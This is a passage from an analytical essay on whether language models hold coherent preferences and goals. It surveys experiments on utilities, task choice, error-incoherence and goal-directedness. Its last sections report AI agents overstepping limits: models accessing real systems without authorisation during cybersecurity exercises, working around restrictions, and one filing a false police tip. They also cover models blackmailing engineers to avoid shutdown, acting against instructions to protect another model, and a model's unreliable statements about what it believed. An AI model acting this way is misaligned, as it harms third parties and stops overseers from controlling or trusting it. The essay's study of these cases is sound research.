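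Another grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half expected if it had no reason to prefer either path. The instructions leave this choice open, as the fifth test requires, so the result is the best sign in these experiments that the model favours something the task doesn't reward.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. But even in grids without a door, the prompt describes how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model may instead be applying this instruction where it isn't needed.

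Researchers could test which explanation is right by labelling the key in the grid but deleting the instructions about what keys do. If the model still went out of its way to collect the key, the preference would more likely come from training.

Researchers could then look inside the model for the source of its tendency to collect keys it doesn't need. A convincing edit would remove that tendency but leave the model able to report where the key is and to fetch it when a door blocks the way. Overwriting the key's activity with that of an empty square wouldn't be enough, because it might only hide the key from the model, as subtracting the cheese pattern often hid the cheese from the maze network.

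## Language models choosing between outcomes and between tasks

The detour for a useless key involved one object in a small grid. Other researchers have asked language models about hundreds of outcomes, or let them choose their own tasks, and checked whether a single ranking fits all the choices.

### Five hundred descriptions of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid hitting the Earth and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, which gave them a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

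They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Brown and Young gave each object in their mazes a single score, but here each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x 92% of the time. With spreads of 1, it should choose x only 76% of the time. The spread allows for a model that is firm about some outcomes and vague about others.

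The simplest check is for cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three outcomes make three pairs, so the choices can come out in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. A model that picked the option it generally favours 90% of the time in every pair would still produce cycles in 9% of triples. It would have to pick that option about 99% of the time to bring the rate down to 1%.

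A low cycle rate doesn't show what the ranking is based on. Any procedure that gives each description a fixed score and picks the higher one avoids cycles, even if the score is the description's letter count. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence against such shallow explanations. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions inside long software repair logs. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same, so they seem to depend on what the descriptions mean.

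The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. In the largest, a linear probe that estimated the utilities from the network's internal activity did almost as well as the direct fit.

Developers would not choose some of these rankings. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

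### Does the ranking guide anything?

Mazeika and colleagues tested in three ways whether models use these utilities, starting with gambles. If a model maximises expected utility, its utility for a 50% chance of $100 should be the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The gap between the gamble's utility and this average shrank as models got larger, including when the model had to supply the odds itself, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

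The second concerned means and ends. The researchers wrote 20 short scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two final ones. For example, if hard work makes promotion likely, a model that values promotion should value hard work too. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit broke down when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, such as hard work making promotion less likely. This would happen if models value hard work for what it leads to, but also if they have simply read many times that hard work is good.

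In the third test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over from one kind of question to another, but the models were still only saying what they would do, since no painting was at risk.

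### Work that the model has to do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show when their choices have consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to measure the second kind in 20 models from ten developers. The model had to name its choice on the first line and then carry it out. There were three experiments:

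- **Length.** The model chose between two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors.
- **Questions.** The model chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories, and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about anything they liked and then had a language model compose questions that would prompt similar writing.
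- **Occupations.** The model chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from an OpenAI collection called GDPval. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but the models didn't know this would happen.

Models chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when both kinds of work required the same length of output. Nearly all models liked leisure questions best, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Ethical judgements and product recommendations ranked near the bottom. Models also avoided obscene questions and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They favoured scientific and technical jobs over jobs in real estate and retail.

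These preferences were strong. Wang and colleagues report them in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, and the most and least preferred categories of question were typically more than 600 points apart. A 600-point gap means that the model chooses the higher-rated category 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments that encourage people to choose honestly by giving them what they choose. Those experiments work because people already care what they get, whereas this one is partly meant to test whether it matters to a language model which task it does. Making the model do the work still rules out the possibility that it names one task and then does another.

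The researchers also gave each model some free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew fractals or ran cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules), while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more tools and covered more topics. This is close to observing an agent with no assigned goal, but sessions lasted at most ten turns and the models faced no obstacles, so it is hard to tell whether they were persistently pursuing something or just passing the time.

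### A habit of picking the first option

A model that tends to choose whichever option comes first is much like the corridor agent with a habit of stepping right. On the GDPval tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option, which means odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two tasks it otherwise ranked equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second. A model with such a bias does badly on the first test, because its choices depend more on the order of the options than on the outcomes. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

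Mazeika and colleagues argue that these habits express indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in either order. When the researchers changed the sum, it chose consistently in both orders, taking the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Counting such cases as ties made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. This explanation is convincing when the options are close in value. If it also explains Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour, that model is nearly indifferent between most of the professional tasks, so the bias is still evidence against a strong ranking.

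Position bias also affects the link between cycles and capability. On the Quora questions, models that scored higher on an index of general capability had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). Wang and colleagues remove the position bias when they calculate preference strength, but not when they count cycles. They put the options in random order, so a model that always took the first one would, in effect, choose between the two tasks at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. Cycles may therefore become rarer partly because stronger models lose the position bias.

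When Wang and colleagues left out models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60. The correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures was −0.43, which with only 14 models could easily be chance. For the GDPval tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25, which shows no clear trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, since a model's choices are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone could run a money pump on the model, but the much weaker filtered results are more relevant to whether capability leads models to rank outcomes.

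### Choices that change with the question

A model's choices can be consistent within one kind of question and still be unstable when the question changes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Their choices contained almost no cycles, and every model was averse to risk. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much the model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. These changes usually left the order of preference intact, and the instability showed only when two options were nearly tied.

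The results for medical decisions were less clear. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked each model how likely the disease was, then looked for the penalties for errors and deferrals that would best explain its decisions. For example, if the penalty is 4 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for deferring, a consistent model should rule out the disease when its probability is below 7.5%, diagnose it above 70% and defer in between.

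The best-fitting costs accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. Even these figures may overstate how consistently the models weigh outcomes, because some models deferred in almost every case. A low enough cost of deferring will explain a model that always defers, but such consistency reveals little about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own earlier estimate of the probability to the prompt, the share they could explain rose to between 85% and 100%. But the severity the models assigned to each error also changed, and they committed to a diagnosis more readily. If a model's judgment of severity were stable, repeating its own estimate in the prompt shouldn't change it.

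Models are also poor at reporting what drives their choices. The costs they claimed to use explained only 24% to 60% of their decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports a similar gap when models chose between options such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the attribute the model named as most important was the one that mattered most in the formula only 61% of the time. A model's choices, which are fairly orderly, are therefore better evidence of what it values than its own account.

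The second test is whether a single ordering predicts choices in new situations. How well models do depends on how new the situation is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' results on 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences with their play in three games about shared resources. The preferences the tests measured didn't consistently predict how models played. However, a description fitted to play in one game helped predict play in the other two, so models' play had some consistency across games that the tests didn't capture.

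### Offering a model what it prefers

A model might rank descriptions of outcomes, rank the tasks it could do next, or act to bring an outcome about. Soares's argument is about the third. A model that prefers metaphor tasks to temperature conversions mostly has a preference about its own conduct, which Byrnes distinguishes from a preference about future states. The outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' study are mostly states of the world, but the models only had to name one, without having to bring it about.

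Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects how it acts. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices. Then they entered the models in a writing competition. They told each model that if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

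| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version's work won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The essays were no better when the models were offered the saving of 1,000 lives than when they were offered nothing.

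The other rows weaken the objections that the models didn't believe in the sponsor or that they put the same effort into everything. A plea for effort improved the work, so the models had room to do better. Harmful outcomes made it worse, so a described consequence can affect what a model writes. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman chose, so training had probably selected for the aversion that affected the work. The models' broad ranking of everything else didn't affect it. This fits the selection reading of the counter-argument, on which a ranking that guides action appears only where training favours one.

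The result is limited because Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time, and quality of writing is only one way a preference could show. They report that another 2026 paper, by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences did predict which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore affect the world through people who take its advice, even if it doesn't make the model try harder.

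None of these experiments puts an obstacle between a model and an outcome it prefers, so the third test is still unresolved. The writing competition comes closest, because writing better was a way for the models to get the outcome they preferred, but they didn't write better.

### A direction that carries the preference

The strongest evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the network's activity after the network had read the task. For tasks left out of the probe's training, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

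A linear probe measures how far a model's activity points in one direction, and researchers can push the activity along that direction. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues pushed it one way on the words describing one task and the opposite way on the words describing the other. The chance of Gemma choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task they favoured. Pushing by the same amount in a random direction had no effect.

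This meets much of the fourth test, because the edit changes what the model chooses and not just how it gets there. Nobody has yet achieved this with the Sokoban network. However, the result concerns tasks rather than states of the world, and the steering result is for one model. The direction may also be broader than a ranking of tasks, and may carry a general signal that something is good or appropriate in the current context. It separates true statements from false ones, and pushing along it can make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

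A model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be evil, its utilities correlated slightly negatively with its usual ones (−0.15). The probe trained on the ordinary assistant still predicted the evil character's utilities better than chance, at 0.24, and pushing along the probe's direction still controlled that character's choices. The researchers found no clear sign of a single ranking underlying all the characters.

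Mazeika and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The utilities a model gave when playing Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave when playing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with those it gave when playing Donald Trump.

These models resemble the driver with the map. They can rate options for almost any character, and the prompt can change the character. They therefore fail the strict form of the fifth test, because their ordering changes with the instructions. But when the prompt doesn't specify a character, the models have a default one with its own preferences. Wang and colleagues' experiments show these preferences in choices that the instructions leave open. Whether the preferences are evidence for Soares's view depends on how the default character acquired them.

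### Imitation or reinforcement learning?

A network that learns to predict human writing has to learn what people prefer. Its training data contains many texts in which people would rather have $500,000 than $10, and few in which they would welcome an asteroid impact. A better predictor should reproduce these preferences more consistently. Imitation alone, without any training on results, could therefore explain why preference cycles become rarer in larger models.

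Two details of Mazeika and colleagues' study support this. Larger models had more similar utilities, even across developers, and the researchers suspect this is because the models' initial training text overlapped. Also, none of the 23 models is a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, which developers train with RL to work through hard problems at length. Orderly rankings of described outcomes therefore appeared without the kind of RL that matters most for Soares's argument. However, the researchers list only chat models, which had all had further training after learning to predict text, so the results can't show that imitation alone was enough.

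Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't purposely train many of the preferences they found. Customers want AIs to do tedious work, and training often rewards it, so an aversion to tedium doesn't help developers commercially. The leisure questions have little to do with the coding and problem-solving that developers reward. Developers also have no obvious reason to train a model to dislike real estate.

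For these reasons, developers probably didn't intend the preferences, but training might still have caused them. Long, tedious lists, for example, give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each item right 99% of the time, it completes a list of 80 perfectly 45% of the time and a list of 160 only 20% of the time. A model trained on tasks where a program accepts only a perfect answer could learn to prefer the shorter list. Nobody can mark a metaphor wrong in the same way, which would explain why the preference is weaker for creative work.

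Wang and colleagues suggest that the reluctance to give unwelcome answers may come from RL on human ratings, since raters tend to mark down answers they don't like. The preference for leisure questions may have an even simpler explanation, because the researchers built those questions from what models write when left alone. A model that chooses them may only be choosing the text it was already most likely to write.

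Comparing the same model before and after RL would help separate these explanations. No known study does this for cycle rates or for how well a single ranking fits a model's choices. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare their models with ones trained only to predict text.

The closest study is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which concerns opinions. It trained three models that had only learned to predict text on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. Every model first learned to imitate the answers. Some were then trained with DPO (which trains a model to favour the better of two answers), GRPO (a form of RL), or both.

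Imitation alone could give a model a political leaning. On questions that divided the two parties, Llama-3.1-8B sided with Democrats in anywhere from 0% to 99% of its answers, depending on the mixture of opinions in its training examples. When the examples favoured one group, most methods made the model favour it even more, but this effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO. For some starting models that already had a leaning, no mixture of opinions in a final round of RL with GRPO restored the balance between the two groups. Brown and Young's maze agents similarly kept a preference for their first goal after training on a second.

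So imitation alone can produce opinions, at least in small models. We can infer little from this about RL on long tasks, because GRPO here trained the models on the same survey questions. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) tracks how models come to weigh competing values in open-ended language during RL. It also cites earlier work in which how much models checked and backtracked after RL depended on the model they started from, so even a clear change after RL may partly reflect what the model had already learned by imitation.

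A clean comparison is also difficult in practice because models that have only learned to predict text don't reliably answer with one of the options offered. A cycle rate measured on such a model might partly reflect its failure to follow the format. For this reason, Liu and colleagues began with imitation in every case.

### How much capability a consistent ranking takes

Even Brown and Young's small maze networks ranked objects fairly consistently, so ranking a few things consistently takes very little capability. Ranking 500 assorted outcomes takes more, if only because a model has to understand that a carbon tax and a new species in the Amazon are different sorts of thing before it can rank either consistently. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found may largely reflect this understanding. If so, greater capability lets a model rank a wider range of outcomes but doesn't necessarily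 make it care more about them.

More reasoning didn't always make choices more consistent. In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, the best-fitting costs explained 82% of GPT-5's decisions when it reasoned as little as possible and 75% when it reasoned a lot. When the prompt included a probability, the best-fitting costs explained more of its decisions when it reasoned a lot.

Zhou and Ackerman's seven models allow a rough comparison between having a ranking and acting on it. The smallest, Qwen3.5 9B, had utilities that predicted 94% of its held-out choices, about the same as the much larger models. None of the seven wrote reliably better for an outcome it ranked highly, in any of the four kinds of writing. If capability eventually turns such rankings into motives, it does so well after the rankings become consistent.

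## Long tasks and inconsistent failures: do stronger agents hold to one aim?

A language model that ranks outcomes consistently when it answers "A" or "B" may still fail to pursue one aim over hundreds of steps. If Soares is right that long tasks require wanting, agents that succeed at them should hold to one target throughout. One way to test this is to give a model the same task many times and compare its mistakes, which should be similar if it steadily pursues the wrong aim and varied if it has no steady aim.

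Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title comes from a 2023 theory by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that as things become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less and less well.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question has only bias, and one that keeps switching between options has a lot of variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

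error-incoherence = variance / error

Both quantities are totals over all questions. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all its mistakes are inconsistent.

Suppose a model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 25%. An improved version has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The improved version has a quarter of the error and half the variance. Its error-incoherence doubled only because bias² fell faster than variance, from 0.30 to 0.05.

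Error-incoherence is the share of a model's mistakes that are inconsistent, while coherence in the money-pump arguments concerns whether choices fit a single ranking. Because error-incoherence covers only mistakes, it can rise in larger models even as preference cycles become rarer.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Developers trained these models with RL to reason at length before answering, so they are closer to what Soares has in mind than the chat models in Mazeika and colleagues' study. The models answered questions about difficult science, general knowledge and their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. Some also repaired software on SWE-bench. Hägele and colleagues usually collected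 at least 30 attempts at each task.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and, on SWE-bench, with the number of actions. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence.

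This shows that the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that gets confused on one attempt may both reason for longer and answer more erratically. Another result also suggests that long reasoning isn't the cause: when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

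In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the same questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. Larger models still made fewer mistakes on hard questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

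Averaging several attempts lowered error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the improved model in the example above, averaging five attempts would cut the variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 50% to about 17%. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

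The paper also includes a small survey that bears more directly on single goals. Five people ranked 60 AI models, living things, famous people and organisations by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The rankings are only impressions, and people may know more about the conflicting aims of a large company than about those of a simple animal.

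### A network that copies an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function was shaped like a bowl in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. The optimiser took small downhill steps, all of the same length. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each and trained the networks to predict the next step from the current position, with every number written out digit by digit.

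The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each then started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, relying on its own predictions. Larger networks ended with less error, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence was higher. Hägele and colleagues conclude that as networks get larger, they learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

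This result makes incoherent errors weaker evidence that a system lacks an aim. The largest networks had the most incoherent errors but also came closest to the bottom of the bowl, so they were heading for roughly the right place despite the scatter in their mistakes. Their aim came from the optimiser they had copied, so the experiment doesn't show whether training creates aims unprompted.

### One ranking with two different scores

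The same problem arises for any noisy agent. Suppose one of Brown and Young's maze agents scores crosses enough above rings that it chooses a cross 69% of the time. Its choices would vary from one attempt to the next even though its ranking stayed the same.

For a result that is simply a pass or a fail, as with each software test in SWE-bench, the formula becomes very simple. If the agent fails a share f of its attempts, then

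error = f, bias² = f², variance = f(1 − f),

and error-incoherence is 1 − f, which is the success rate. If the developers wanted the maze agent to reach crosses, it fails 31% of the time and its error-incoherence is 69%. If they wanted rings, it fails 69% of the time and its error-incoherence is 31%. The agent, its ranking and the scatter in its choices are identical in both cases.

A model could also write thirty different bad repairs that all fail the same test, and its error-incoherence on that test would be zero. A consistent mistake doesn't require a ranking either. The corridor agent with a habit of stepping right walks away from cell 5 every time someone puts it down in cell 7, so its error is all bias. A language model with one mistaken belief about chemistry may also give the same wrong answer every time.

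Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They chose tasks with clear right answers because bias has no meaning without a target, and they write that finding hidden goals remains important. They also divide bias into two gaps. The first is between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the second is between what training rewards and what the developers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it will come to dominate as models improve where developers reward the wrong thing. That would be a consistent failure by a capable agent, the kind that most concerns Soares.

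They give two reasons to expect incoherence anyway. The first is that very few of the ways a system could behave optimise one fixed quantity. This is weak by itself, because very few possible networks play grandmaster-level chess, yet training finds them. The second is that small deviations add up over a long run unless something corrects them. This is more convincing, but it also fits Soares's argument, since an agent that finishes a long task must have corrected most of its deviations. The models' failures may therefore be inconsistent even if their successes depend on keeping to one aim.

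One of their examples does bear on lasting preferences. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its choice between the two answers changed on almost every attempt. That would be hard to reconcile with a firm preference for staying switched on. But they picked this example because its answers were among the most variable.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. A newer case shows similar variation between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of them. If we count each run as a pass or a fail, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or 79%. But the model might have had the same aim in all 43 runs and varied only in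 how far it went to achieve it.

### Models that don't use all their ability

An agent can also fall short by not trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal they have received:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

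A goal-directedness score of 1 means that a model does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are weak, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, but it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

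They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks, running each version 30 times:

- build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool with random errors;
- divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible;
- build those two towers while 20% of actions change at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear as distractions;
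- do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate how well a model could do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately, such as finding the height of a single block. They then simulated its performance on the larger task if it applied the same skill throughout.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. The tool for measuring blocks is typically off by 10% of a block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 readings reduces that error to 0.2 cm, and there was no limit on readings. Yet every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower.

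The length of the conversation wasn't the main reason. When the researchers led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top. So how fully a model pursues an assigned goal seems to be a fairly stable trait, which training could strengthen or weaken. This trait is different from skill, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only job, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement.

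Everitt and colleagues measured how strongly models pursue the goal in the prompt, not any goal they might already have. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early might be trading accuracy for brevity. A low score could therefore mean that the model pursues the prompted goal weakly or that it has a competing preference. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by offering a tool that returns fifty readings at once. A model that stops early only to keep its answer short should use the tool.

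### Agents that work for hours

Agents now often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the 2023 discussion, Soares expected agents like these to show more signs of wanting things, while a commenter expected them to do the work without goals that hold across situations. The most detailed evidence comes from cases where such agents did something they shouldn't have.

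In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed or misread evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task", of cooperation between agents or of attempts to escape oversight.

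Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases from a wider range of work. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

These agents do well on the third test because they found other ways to proceed when the usual one was blocked. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested in 2025 often didn't measure a block a second time, even though they could, so the contrast supports Soares's expectation that agents capable of long tasks will be persistent. But the people who set the tasks supplied the targets, as the commenter predicted.

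In one October case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page that collects them, so this case needn't be an exception, because the model could have sent one without caring about the murder.

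### Finishing the task or respecting the limit

An instruction to reach a target may not cover what to do when a restriction gets in the way. The prompts in the four cybersecurity incidents, for instance, didn't list which systems were part of the exercise. Where the instructions leave such a choice open, the fifth test can still apply. If a model puts finishing ahead of staying within limits across many unrelated tasks, it has a steady preference that no single prompt supplied. Such a model would resemble the driver who doesn't care about the destination but wants the fare. Training that scores only the final result could produce this preference, since a workaround that the scoring program doesn't detect gets the same score as an honest solution.

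A less worrying explanation is that the model wrongly believes the workaround is allowed. Anthropic investigated this by restarting models partway through a run and changing the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the evidence suggested nobody had authorised its actions, so its behaviour depended at least partly on what it believed was permitted.

Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that part of the task.

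Mythos 5's behaviour could reflect a ranking in which finishing a task counts for almost as much as avoiding harm. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from finishing, loses H units if it harms someone, and stops only when it is at least 95% sure of causing harm. At 95% it is indifferent between finishing and stopping, so 1 = 0.95H and H is about 1.05. Such an agent would treat harming a stranger as only about 5% worse than leaving its task unfinished.

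That calculation depends on what the agent believes, and here the model's own account is unreliable. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the preceding work, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Pursuing the task seems to have influenced what the model said it believed. Anthropic had relied on such statements in July, when it reported that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should have been more careful.

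Users can make the opposite mistake and see a hidden aim where there is none. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses claims that Claude silently sabotages people's projects, especially in machine learning, and argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. During training, Anthropic had openly limited Claude Fable 5.2's ability at some kinds of AI research, so poor work there could come from lack of skill. Everitt and colleagues' measure is meant to separate unwillingness from inability, but it would fail if a model held back on the small tests of skill as well as on the full task.

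The source of the models' tendency to press on is unclear. Anthropic found examples of the biased reasoning in records of RL training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single cause. Adding exercises designed to teach good conduct to the RL training reduced the problem. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the tendency grew automatically with each generation, the newer models should have done worse. Anthropic treats the comparison with caution because the newer models always stated before acting that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

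### Motives that nobody assigned

Simulated workplaces provide better evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2025 in which models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In later simulations, Anthropic found models acting against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation's result.

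An aim like this would meet the fifth test if it appeared across many settings and instructions. But the researchers wrote these scenarios to make a conflict tempting, and a model may be continuing the story it was given. The blackmail tests also used models from before agents could often finish a day's work, so the behaviour doesn't require that ability. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests, which suggests that further training can change whatever produced it.

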